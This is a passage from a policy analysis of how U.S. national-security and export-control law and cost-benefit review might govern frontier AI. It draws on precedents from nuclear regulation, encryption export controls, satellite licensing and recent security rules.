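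The decision would not stop a president from using IEEPA to block foreign access to a model, since the act expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" certain foreign transactions. The act's exception for informational materials would be a greater obstacle to such a block. A domestic testing rule would fail because IEEPA covers only transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and an American company testing its own model for American customers normally involves no such interest.

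This reasoning applies more directly to the Defense Production Act. Inferring a power to order tests from a power to require reports is similar to inferring a power to tax from a power to regulate. A court would probably reject that inference, as well as the use of priority orders to control which models a developer may sell to the public.

Commerce's broad reading of "export" has a similar weakness, because it departs from BIS's long-standing position on cloud software. But the Supreme Court decided the tariff case by interpreting the statute, whereas a company suing under ECRA must show a clear and extreme violation, so Commerce could win even if it misread "export". A company that ignored the letter and was prosecuted could probably get a judge to read the word under the ordinary rules of interpretation, but ECRA allows prison terms of up to 20 years.

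## How has the United States governed earlier technologies through national-security law?

The United States has used security law several times to control technology that private companies wanted to sell. The most useful precedents for AI are nuclear energy, encryption software and commercial satellite images. In each case, officials kept important evidence to themselves, and foreign competition later pushed them to loosen the controls. Of the three, only nuclear energy could cause an accidental disaster at home, and Congress eventually gave it a separate safety regulator.

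### Nuclear energy

A year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* to keep the means of making atomic bombs under government control. The act created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member civilian body. The AEC owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough of either for a bomb. The act also restricted all data on atomic weapons, on making these materials and on using them for power, except data the AEC decided was harmless to publish. A private scientist's idea could therefore be secret from the moment the scientist had it. Anyone who disclosed such data to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

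Although Congress created a government monopoly, it still left the AEC subject to the APA, which had become law less than two months earlier. Section 14 of the 1946 act applied the APA's rules on court review to the AEC immediately and left the rest of the APA unchanged, including its exemption for military functions. Before the AEC could license an industrial use of atomic energy, it also had to report on the "social, political, economic, and international effects", an early form of impact analysis, and wait 90 days while Congress considered the report. ECRA, by contrast, exempts BIS from APA review.

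In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, attribute the change mainly to fear of falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. The 1954 act required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to develop weapons, promote the nuclear industry and protect the public from the industry's hazards. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as the safety regulator's own historians, conclude that one agency could not do all three well.

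The AEC soon withheld a safety finding. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts concluded that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC offered the panel's report to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. It then approved construction three to one. The next year Congress made the panel permanent by law, made its reports on licences public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes, but they were part of an insurance bill it badly wanted for the industry.

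The secrecy continued despite public hearings. In the 1960s power companies ordered reactors far larger than any in operation. Between 1963 and 1969, while the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant was on order and under construction, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger ones. Engineers realized that a meltdown in a reactor this large might break through the containment building, so safety depended on the emergency cooling system. In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho found that about 90% of the emergency water escaped without reaching the core. The test core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. But the AEC withheld the result even from the oversight committee while hurrying to write interim standards.

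News of the tests led critics to demand a halt to licensing, and the AEC held hearings on the standards. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. They showed that the AEC's own experts disagreed about the standards, and the final rule made what Walker and Wellock call small but important changes. The courts also checked the AEC. In July 1971 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new environmental law in its licensing rules, and the AEC decided not to appeal.

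By 1974, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to handle promotion and safety. President Nixon had asked for a new agency partly in the hope of licensing plants faster. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, and the NRC took over the safety work when it opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

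It is hard to say how much safer the split made reactors. In 1979 about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the problem. The AEC had approved the plant's design, and the containment building held. Fewer than 20 of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected and circulated the information. The NRC responded by creating an office to study operating data, toughening operator training and stationing at least two inspectors at each site. These improvements came from ordinary safety regulation, and secrecy would have made some of them harder.

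### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government long treated it much like nuclear secrets, and the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) studied the two in one report. By the 1990s, ordinary software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. A State Department official told a court that the spread of encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications from American intelligence.

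The State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required an arms-export licence. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which kept the controls strict. Posting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it unless the author took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. Commerce exempted other software that was already public or available from foreign sources, but not encryption software.

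Companies could do little to contest the government's evidence. President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 declared that facts about the foreign availability of encryption could not be disclosed or reviewed in court without putting classified information at risk. Courts could not review licence denials either, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) advised that a constitutional claim was about the only way to get a case into court. Companies face much the same problem today under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA).

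Daniel Bernstein brought such a claim over Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is extremely hard to reverse. Bernstein used Snuffle to show how to build encryption from a hash function, partly to prove that the distinction made no sense. The State Department first told him that he needed a licence for the program, an English version of its instructions and an academic paper about it. After he sued, it said the paper did not need one.

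In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is a way of expressing scientific ideas. It found that the export rules violated the First Amendment because they combined a requirement for permission before publication with almost unlimited official discretion, no firm deadline for a final decision and no court review. It also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software companies said they had good reason not to criticize the regulators who controlled their licences.

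On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that a trial judge had earlier blocked enforcement of the rules against users of Snuffle, in August 1997, but suspended her order during the appeal.

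Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that source code was mainly functional. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but sent the case back because the government had changed the rules. Neither case ended with an appeals court striking down the controls.

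The government had announced the change in September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the Bernstein opinion. New rules issued in January 2000 let companies sell ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and let programmers post open source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuits added pressure, but the software industry and its allies in Congress had been seeking similar changes for years. Some controls remained, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, updated in January 2020, still lists encryption among the items controlled for foreign-policy reasons.

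Nobody established a reliable figure for what the controls cost American companies. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a research group that opposed the controls and supported Bernstein in court, projected losses to the economy of roughly $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The range is wide because lost sales are hard to estimate.

The effect on security at home is clearer. For much of the 1990s, companies could readily export software only if its keys were 40 bits long. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys in about 18 minutes. The rules did not limit encryption inside the United States, but some Americans used the weaker export versions, and programmers left support for weak keys in their products for years. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked modern browsers and websites into using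 weakened keys from the export era. The policy was meant to protect intelligence gathering, but it was still making ordinary Americans less secure fifteen years after the government loosened it. The value of the intelligence it preserved is secret, so this harm does not prove that the policy was a mistake overall.

### Commercial satellite images

Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, private companies need a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, to run satellites that take pictures of the Earth. The main worry was that companies would sell images that revealed American military operations. The government limited how sharp some images could be and restricted night-time pictures. It could also order companies to limit the images they took or sold when security required it, a power known as shutter control.

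NOAA was unusually frank about the weaknesses of this system in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020). Officials from several departments set licence conditions without public comment, even when these applied to every satellite company. Only the government and existing licence holders knew the conditions. NOAA thinks the system largely protected national security at first, because American companies were often the only source of such images. Satellite imaging posed no comparable danger of accidents at home.

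Foreign competition then made many of the limits pointless. When NOAA last updated its rules, in 2006, there were roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020, foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 others, and over 40 foreign countries had such satellites. American companies could not sell radar images with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images down to 0.24 metres. NOAA conceded that its restrictions might have encouraged companies to set up abroad.

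NOAA published a proposal to relax the rules in May 2019 and received 27 comments. It had planned to sort satellites by how much risk they posed to security, with stricter conditions for the riskier group. Companies objected that nearly all commercial satellites would land in that group. NOAA therefore adopted a test that several commenters and its own advisory committee had suggested, based on whether customers could already get similar images elsewhere:

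- If foreign companies or others outside NOAA's control offer similar images, the satellite faces only minimal conditions and no shutter control.
- If only other American companies do, shutter control still applies.
- If nobody does, the Defense or State Department can also ask for special conditions. These last one year, with up to two one-year extensions if the department can justify them. Only a request from the secretary of defense or state can extend them further.

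The final 2020 rule on licensing private remote sensing systems won wide approval from industry and from many people in government, The Space Review (2020) reported. The Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership* says that the government can no longer impose new conditions on a company after issuing its licence. According to the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*, the rule was still the basis of the regulations in August 2026.

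NOAA's rule very probably went through OIRA review. NOAA called it significant under Executive Order 12866, and GAO, Congress's auditor, received it as a major rule, a label only OIRA can assign. NOAA did not use the order's exclusion for military and foreign-affairs rules, even though the rule concerned military secrets and carried out duties under the Outer Space Treaty. NOAA also took public comments before the rule took effect, which BIS did not do for the AI Diffusion Rule.

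NOAA's economic analysis was thin. It considered five alternatives and estimated that annual paperwork would fall from 110 hours to 21. But NOAA said the rule would impose no extra costs on society, without estimating the costs that sharper images might impose on the armed forces. It called the security benefit of keeping the industry in the United States "admittedly difficult to quantify". Some security rules from 2024 and 2025 included fuller economic analysis.

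### Which features carry over to frontier AI?

| | Nuclear energy | Encryption | Satellite images | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers? | Yes | No | At first | Yes |
| Easy to copy? | Designs, but not the material | Yes | Images, but not satellites | Weights, once someone has them |
| Foreign rivals? | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially after 2006 | Yes |
| Serious accidents at home? | Yes | No | No | Possible |

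Frontier AI most resembles nuclear energy before a model is released. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies exceeded its reporting thresholds, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. The government could adapt the two-step reactor licence by requiring one approval before a very large training run and another before release. The AEC allowed construction of the Lake Erie reactor while important safety questions were unresolved, which suggests a weakness in this design. A regulator may find it hard to refuse the second approval after a company has spent billions of dollars. Developers also train models larger than any they have run before, much as power companies ordered ever larger reactors.

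Nuclear control relied on a scarce material that the government could own and count, but anyone who steals an AI model's weights can copy them indefinitely. Supporters of the comparison between nuclear technology and AI reply that advanced chips are also scarce and countable. That argument is stronger for training, which takes a huge number of chips, than for running a finished model, which takes far fewer. The government also owned most of the nuclear industry in 1946, whereas private companies built frontier AI, so a similar monopoly today would mean buying or seizing those companies' models.

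After release, a model with public weights looks more like encryption, because export rules cannot recall a file that people around the world have downloaded. Developers who oppose controls can also point out that keeping a strong product from foreigners may mean offering a weak one at home. The two technologies differ most in the danger they pose. Strong encryption mostly protected its users, so its spread made Americans safer in many ways, but a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen has no such protective effect. Hacking ability is a closer match, since defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Frontier models are also much harder to make. Very few organizations can train one, while almost anyone with the right skills could write something like Snuffle, whose source code took up fewer than four printed pages.

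The legal comparison is also weaker than it appears, because the Bernstein panel stressed that people read source code, and nobody can read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea. The panel left open whether the Constitution protects object code in the same way as source code. A developer could still use the panel's reasoning to challenge a licensing system with vague standards and no deadlines, but the opinion was withdrawn and does not bind other courts.

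To account for foreign rivals, AI regulators could borrow NOAA's test for satellite licensing and ask whether a similar capability is already available elsewhere before restricting an American company. If Commerce had applied such a test in June 2026 and accepted Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the disputed software flaws, it would have had little reason to restrict Fable 5 over them. Temporary conditions, which a department would have to justify extending, could also suit a technology that changes every few months.

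But NOAA's test is based on the idea that a restriction is useless if a foreign company sells the same thing. That holds for secrets, since one foreign photograph can reveal a naval base, but not for accidents, because each unsafe model adds its own risk. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building, but that gave the United States no reason to build reactors without one. A domestic AI rule meant only to keep a capability from rivals will lose much of its justification once they catch up, but a rule meant to prevent accidents will not.

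Preventing accidents also requires companies to learn from each other's mistakes, which reactor operators had failed to do before Three Mile Island. The hypothetical incident-reporting rule could help AI developers do this, but only if the agency shares useful findings with them. If it kept every report secret on security grounds, another company could repeat an error the government already knew about.

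## Have national-security rules been put through cost-benefit analysis?

Yes, several recent security rules went through OIRA review with a cost-benefit analysis, including two that cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For those two, the agencies estimated the costs in dollars and described the security benefits in words. Circular A-4 allows this, and it also offers break-even analysis as a way to judge a rule whose benefits nobody can estimate.

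### How break-even analysis works

In a break-even analysis, officials calculate how large a rule's benefits would have to be to match its costs, then judge whether benefits of that size are plausible. The 2003 circular, which also calls this threshold analysis, tells agencies to use it when effects they cannot quantify are likely to be important.

Executive Order 12866 requires a "reasoned determination" that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and states that some of both are difficult to quantify. An agency can therefore make this judgment without proving in dollars that the benefits are larger. OMB quoted this passage of the order in the 2023 version of Circular A-4.

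For a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe, the expected yearly benefit is the cut in the catastrophe's annual probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. The rule breaks even when that benefit equals its annual cost, so:

required cut in annual probability = annual cost ÷ loss

Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The rule must cut the yearly probability by 0.0005, which is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

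| Loss from the catastrophe | Required cut in yearly probability | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 200 |
| $1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 |
| $10 trillion | 0.005 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 |
| $100 trillion | 0.0005 percentage points | 1 in 200,000 |

Federal agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $13 million. At that value, a $1 trillion loss corresponds to about 77,000 deaths, and a pandemic that killed a million Americans would cost $13 trillion, not counting illness or lost output.

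The method avoids some of the arguments over the circular. The discount rate hardly matters if a rule's cost and its protection fall in the same year, and the agency does not have to choose a single probability of catastrophe.

But the calculation does not show that the rule achieves the required cut. That depends partly on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with, so two people can accept the same break-even figure and still disagree about the rule. If the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss is 1 in 100 without the $500 million rule, the rule has to remove 5% of the risk to break even. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it has to remove half. At 1 in 10,000, even a rule that removed all the risk would not break even, because the expected loss is only $100 million a year.

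Break-even analysis also does little to help an agency choose between versions of a rule, since a weak version and a strict one may both seem likely to pass. The agency has to compare the extra cost of the strict version with its extra benefit. If the strict version costs $300 million a year more, it must cut the probability by a further 0.03 percentage points to break even. The agency must also count any new danger the rule creates, for example if testing delays a model that defenders need.

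### Homeland-security rules after 2001

Agencies faced the same problem with terrorism. In February 2003, OMB asked the public how agencies could better forecast the anti-terrorism benefits of homeland-security rules, and the rules' direct and indirect costs (OMB 2003). The same notice included a draft of the guidelines that became Circular A-4 that September, so OMB knew when it issued the circular that agencies would have to apply it to security rules.

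The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) turned to break-even analysis, which calculates how much terrorism a rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. In one of the best-known examples, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, analyzed a 2008 requirement that Americans returning by land from Canada or Mexico show a passport or similar document. Using a commercial model built for insurers, they estimated that the United States could expect to lose $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year to terrorism, depending on the value they placed on deaths and injuries. The requirement had to reduce that loss by 7% to 13% to cover its cost.

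Those figures imply a cost of about $350 million a year. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to between 14% and 26%. Willis and LaTourrette's calculation showed how much officials had to believe the rule would reduce risk to justify its cost, but it provided no evidence that checking documents at the border would stop one attack in ten.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens airline passengers, used break-even analysis for its rule on full-body scanners. TSA had introduced the scanners without taking public comments. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit held that TSA should have taken comments, but let it keep using the scanners in the meantime. TSA published a proposed rule in 2013 and a final rule in 2016, with an analysis that compared the scanners' cost with the losses from attacks on airliners.

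Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, made their own calculation in 2011. They assumed that the scanners would cost $1.2 billion a year and reduce the risk by 5% to 10%, and that a successful attack would cost $2 billion to $50 billion. On their average results, the scanners' benefits would exceed their cost only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise originate from American airports.

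In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart criticize officials more broadly for concentrating on worst cases and neglecting how unlikely they were. They calculated that the increase in homeland-security spending since 2001 was worth its cost only if it prevented 1,667 attacks a year on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, or more than four a day. A defender of the spending could answer that attacks were rare because the security worked. That is difficult to test, but the security would have had to stop a great many unseen plots to reach four a day. Break-even analysis can therefore count against a security measure, at least where people have some idea of how often the harm occurs.

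DHS's own analyses were not very reliable. A National Academies committee concluded in 2010 that, apart from its work on natural disasters, none of the department's methods of risk analysis was yet good enough to support its decisions. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes using cost-benefit analysis for national security, also points out that OMB's annual reports on the benefits and costs of regulation excluded virtually all of the department's rules.

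Security rules can also have costs that are hard to measure in money. After the September 11 attacks, the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, argued that the government owed citizens a clear account of how much security they gained by giving up other American values. The main such cost of body scanners was lost privacy, and for a frontier AI rule it might be less freedom to publish research or model weights.

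### Three recent security rules

Three rules from the last months of the Biden administration are closer to a frontier AI rule because they concern data and advanced technology. All three rely on IEEPA, which, unlike ECRA, has no general exemption from public comment.

| | Outbound investment (Treasury, 2024) | Bulk data (Justice, January 2025) | Connected vehicles (Commerce, January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
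| Exemption claimed | The APA's foreign affairs exemption | From the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act | None |
| Public comment first? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OIRA review? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Estimated cost | Compared with no regulation; commenters called the first estimate too low | About $459 million a year | $160 million to $250 million a year |
| Security benefit | Described in words | Described in words | Described in words |

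The connected-vehicles rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It bars carmakers and importers from using certain communications equipment and automated-driving software from suppliers linked to China or Russia. BIS feared that those governments could take data from American cars or control the cars remotely. It first considered regulating six vehicle systems but narrowed the list to two after a round of comments. BIS published the formal proposal on 26 September 2024 and the final rule 112 days later.

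OIRA placed the rule in the costliest class under Executive Order 12866, so BIS prepared a full regulatory impact analysis. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), BIS put no dollar value on the benefits, which included a lower chance of a "catastrophic attack" through connected cars. If such an attack would cost $100 billion, a rule costing $250 million a year would break even by cutting the yearly probability of an attack by 0.25 percentage points, or 1 in 400.

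In public comments, companies told BIS that it had underestimated the work of tracing their suppliers, so BIS nearly doubled its estimate of each company's initial cost, to between $56,671 and $77,055. It also dropped a requirement to submit detailed lists of components, which reduced the later paperwork. Even if all 215 companies that BIS thought the rule might affect paid the higher initial figure, the total would be under $17 million. Most of the rule's cost must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from changing suppliers. The public would have learned far more from a similar analysis of the H200 rule a year later than it did from BIS's estimate of paperwork hours.

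The bulk-data rule, the Department of Justice's *Provisions Pertaining to Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data* (2024), prohibits or restricts deals that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large collections of Americans' sensitive data. It covers, for example, genomic data on more than 100 people and precise location data from more than 1,000 devices. The department answered 75 timely comments on its proposal, according to GAO's *Department of Justice* (2025). It claimed one exemption, concluding that the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act did not apply because the whole rule addressed a national emergency. The rule still stood after the change of administration, and a grace period for enforcement ended on 8 July 2025, according to McDermott's *Navigating DOJ’s Final Rule on Preventing Access to Bulk US Sensitive Data* (2025).

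The Department of Justice expected the rule to affect about 4,500 companies, roughly 90% of them small. It called the security benefits difficult to quantify but expected them to "far outweigh" the costs. One benefit it listed was making it harder for hostile countries to develop biological weapons, a danger that a frontier AI rule would also address. The department also said the rule would protect well over 100 million Americans. The rule costs $459 million a year, or less than $5 a year for each of them, so it breaks even if protecting each person is worth that much on average.

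Parts of the department's reasoning were weak. It compared the rule's cost with the $176 billion revenue of the wider data-processing industry, which suggests that the industry can afford the rule but doesn't show that the rule is worth having. It said indirect costs were too speculative to estimate, but still concluded that the benefits would outweigh them. An opponent could fairly object that the department gave uncertain costs less weight than uncertain benefits.

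The department's handling of secret evidence is a better model. It used classified sources but said that the unclassified evidence alone fully supported the rule, and that the rule would have been the same without the classified material. This weakens the argument that agencies must keep security rules away from public comment because the evidence is secret. An agency writing about AI and biological weapons could similarly rely on published tests and keep the most dangerous details out of the public record.

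Treasury's rule on outbound investment prohibits some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report others. Treasury said the rulemaking "pertains to a foreign affairs function of the United States" and was therefore exempt from the APA's requirements for public comment. It took comments anyway, because the president's order called for them. It also submitted the rule to OIRA and analysed its costs and benefits, even though Executive Order 12866 uses the same phrase, "pertain to", in its exclusion for foreign affairs rules.

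Treasury had used that exclusion before, in its 2020 rule on foreign investment in American companies, which GAO received as a major rule. Treasury stated that the order's general requirements did not apply because the rule related to a foreign affairs function, and it also cited its 2018 agreement with OMB. Treasury thus treated two investment rules differently within five years, which suggests that the choice between exclusion and review depends on policy as well as on a rule's subject.

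Treasury also set a threshold for AI models through the ordinary process in the outbound rule. It had proposed three possible levels of computing power for the general prohibition, and several commenters asked for the highest, 10^26 operations. Treasury chose 10^25 for most models and 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, explaining that these levels captured Chinese models with implications for national security. It gave way to commenters on another point. The proposal had exempted money that investors were already bound to provide to investment funds under commitments made before 9 August 2023. The final rule moved that date to 2 January 2025, when the rule took effect.

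### What this implies for a frontier AI rule

The connected-vehicles and bulk-data rules are good evidence that Circular A-4 is less of a barrier than people often suppose. Their benefits depended on hostile acts whose probability the agencies could not measure, and OIRA cleared both without requiring a dollar value for security. An agency writing a frontier AI rule could also omit a dollar value for security and strengthen its case with a break-even table.

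In the earlier example, where the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 100, a $500 million testing rule pays for itself if it prevents one in twenty catastrophes. The agency could support that prevention rate with evidence on how often tests find dangerous abilities, how often developers then add safeguards, and how well the safeguards work. It would also have to defend the 1-in-100 estimate, which evidence about tests cannot settle.

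Mueller and Stewart's criticism applies here too. An agency that assumes a $100 trillion loss can make almost any rule appear worthwhile, because the rule needs to cut the yearly probability of that loss by only 1 in 200,000, which is too small a change to measure. The agency should therefore show several losses and starting probabilities, and state what share of the risk the rule must remove in each case. A reader who thinks the starting probability is 1 in 10,000 could see that the rule can't be justified if the loss is $1 trillion, and must remove half the risk if the loss is $10 trillion.

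The costs of an AI rule may be as hard to estimate as its benefits. If testing delayed useful models and cost the public $5 billion a year in lost medical and economic gains, the required cut in the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss would rise to 0.5 percentage points, or 1 in 200. Comments from developers and their customers would help the agency estimate that cost, as carmakers' comments helped BIS.

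The three precedents also had political advantages. Each carried out an executive order, so OIRA, which works for the president, had little reason to block it. Each also targeted named foreign countries, whereas a domestic testing rule would restrict American companies at home. A president who wanted a frontier AI rule could probably get it similar treatment, but an agency acting without White House support could not count on that.

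Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order, is now probably a bigger obstacle than the circular, because even a very favourable break-even result does not reduce the savings an agency must find elsewhere. An agency that takes comments first, as Commerce and Justice did, would also find it harder to get that order's national-security exemption.

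## Should rules on catastrophic AI risk skip cost-benefit review?

Rules on catastrophic AI risk probably shouldn't skip cost-benefit review as a class, though some emergency measures should. Supporters of skipping it can point to the need for speed, secret evidence, benefits that nobody can measure, and the risk that reviewers will weaken a rule. But each argument mostly supports dropping one step (OIRA review, the Circular A-4 analysis, or public comment), and a rule can skip one and keep the others.

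### Speed

Developers release new models every few months, while a federal rule can take years. In a 2009 study of 16 rules, GAO found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. If an agency spent four years writing a test for today's models, those models could be obsolete before the test became compulsory. A long public process also gives a developer a reason to publish its model's weights before the rule takes effect, and no later rule can recall them.

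Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has defended acting fast. He claimed that Anthropic came under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a jailbroken model, and said people could count on the administration to "act with urgency should there ever be a real issue" (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), BIS said it issued its three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as interim final rules partly to stop buyers from stockpiling.

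OIRA review accounts for little of the four years, however. Its standard limits of 90 days for a proposed rule and 45 for the final version make up about 9% of the total. Adding a 60-day comment period raises the share to about 13%. Extensions can increase these figures, and GAO had only limited information on timing, but agencies probably spend most of the four years on research, drafting and internal approvals. Officials also told GAO that the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Regulatory Flexibility Act generally took more of their resources than the requirements OMB had added since 2003, when it issued Circular A-4. An agency whose rule was exempt from OIRA review would still have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act.

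The argument for skipping cost-benefit review is much stronger when people are already using a dangerous model. An agency could restrict the model at once under the APA's good-cause exception, then take comments and analyse costs for any lasting rule that follows. But acting fast makes mistakes more likely, and Commerce never published its evidence for the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models.

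### Classified evidence

An AI rule may depend on intelligence about foreign theft, or on test results that would help someone build a weapon. Donohue quotes a 1948 Supreme Court decision on why judges hesitate in cases that involve secret information. The Court said the president has intelligence reports that "are not and ought not to be published to the world", and that it would be intolerable for judges to overturn his decisions without that information.

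The need to protect classified evidence can justify keeping some of it out of a public notice, but it is a poor reason to avoid OIRA review. An agency can show the evidence to OIRA staff who have clearance. It can also write a classified cost-benefit analysis and publish a summary. Even courts can review classified evidence if Congress provides for it. Donohue describes a law that lets judges set aside a group's designation as a foreign terrorist organization if the designation lacks substantial support in the record or in "classified information submitted to the court".

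TSA's rule on body scanners shows the danger of keeping a whole analysis secret. In its proposal, TSA said its risk analysis showed that the chance of a successful attack generally fell as it deployed scanners, but that the results were classified. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, asked TSA to declassify the study, pointing out that undercover agents had since defeated the agency's security measures 95% of the time. That figure does not isolate the scanners, and the study may have allowed for such failures, but outsiders could not check. In a formal comment on the proposal, Cato argued that the secrecy also undermined the executive orders on regulatory review.

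### Benefits that resist numbers

The benefit of a testing rule is preventing a disaster. If a review lists a large cost but leaves that benefit unquantified, an official may treat the benefit as zero. The Center for Progressive Reform opposes any use of cost-benefit analysis for national security.

Circular A-4 does not tell officials to count a benefit as zero when it has no dollar figure, and OIRA cleared the connected-vehicles and bulk-data rules without one for security. Graham and Noe (2026) say in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* that cost-benefit analysis is not inherently for or against regulation. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, which they admit may bias them. An official who dislikes a rule can still use the missing figure against it, but could do so in any meeting about the rule, with or without Circular A-4.

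An agency that skipped the circular might also have to justify its rule's costs in court. Graham and Noe list several recent cases in which judges struck down rules partly because the benefits did not bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, rejected a requirement for GPS trackers on fishing boats. In 2026 a federal judge in Texas vacated a Federal Trade Commission rule that had tripled the cost of notifying the government about planned mergers.

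Graham and Noe welcome this trend. Courts elsewhere may demand less, but opponents of an AI rule could look for a plaintiff in Texas and sue there, and an agency that had never compared costs with benefits would be poorly prepared to answer them. ECRA would block most such challenges, but only to an export rule.

### Delay and dilution during review

A safety agency may fear that OIRA will weaken its rule after private meetings with the industry, or that other departments will insist on exceptions. OIRA does change rules. It has reviewed between 500 and 700 significant proposed and final rules a year since 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. That report also summarizes GAO's *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003), which examined 85 rules and found that OIRA had a significant effect on more than a third of them. Its most common effect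 was to suggest changes to the explanatory language.

That study focused on health, safety and environmental rules that agencies had withdrawn or that OIRA had sent back or changed, so the share among all rules is probably lower. In GAO's 2009 study, OIRA's review led to changes in 10 of 12 rules, and about half of those changes affected the text of the rule itself.

These studies don't establish whether the changes made rules weaker or better. The Cato Institute compared cost estimates for the proposed and final versions of 160 final rules from 2012 and 2013, 111 of which OIRA had reviewed. The estimated cost rose by an average of $137.1 million, whereas one would expect it to fall if review and comment mostly weakened rules.

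But this is weak evidence that rules became stricter. The average percentage increase was 401%, which suggests that a few extreme cases had a large influence. An estimate can also rise because companies correct it, as carmakers did for the connected-vehicles rule, even if the rule's duties stay the same or shrink. OIRA also reviews most significant rules before agencies propose them, so the comparison would miss any weakening at that stage.

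The military and foreign-affairs exclusion would give the agency little protection from a hostile White House, since a president who wanted a weaker rule could tell the agency head to write one.

### What each step adds

| Step skipped | What the rule loses | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA review | Formal objections from other departments, a second look at the analysis, and the public log of meetings | The agency's own analysis and public comment |
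| Circular A-4 analysis | A comparison with alternatives and an estimate of the full costs | OIRA review and public comment |
| Public comment | Corrections from outsiders and the agency's duty to answer them | OIRA review and the analysis |

Agencies have already used some of these steps without the others. BIS took public comment on its 2024 reporting proposal without a cost-benefit analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission long took comments on its rules without OIRA review.

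Graham and Noe argue that OIRA is useful because an agency devoted to one mission can develop "tunnel vision". An AI safety agency might overlook the harm of delaying a model that hospitals or network defenders need, and the departments responsible for those users could point this out during review. They also calculate that if OIRA improved the costs or benefits of a single $1 billion rule by 10%, the gain would cover its annual budget of under $10 million ten times over. The 10% is an assumption, so the calculation only illustrates what OIRA could achieve.

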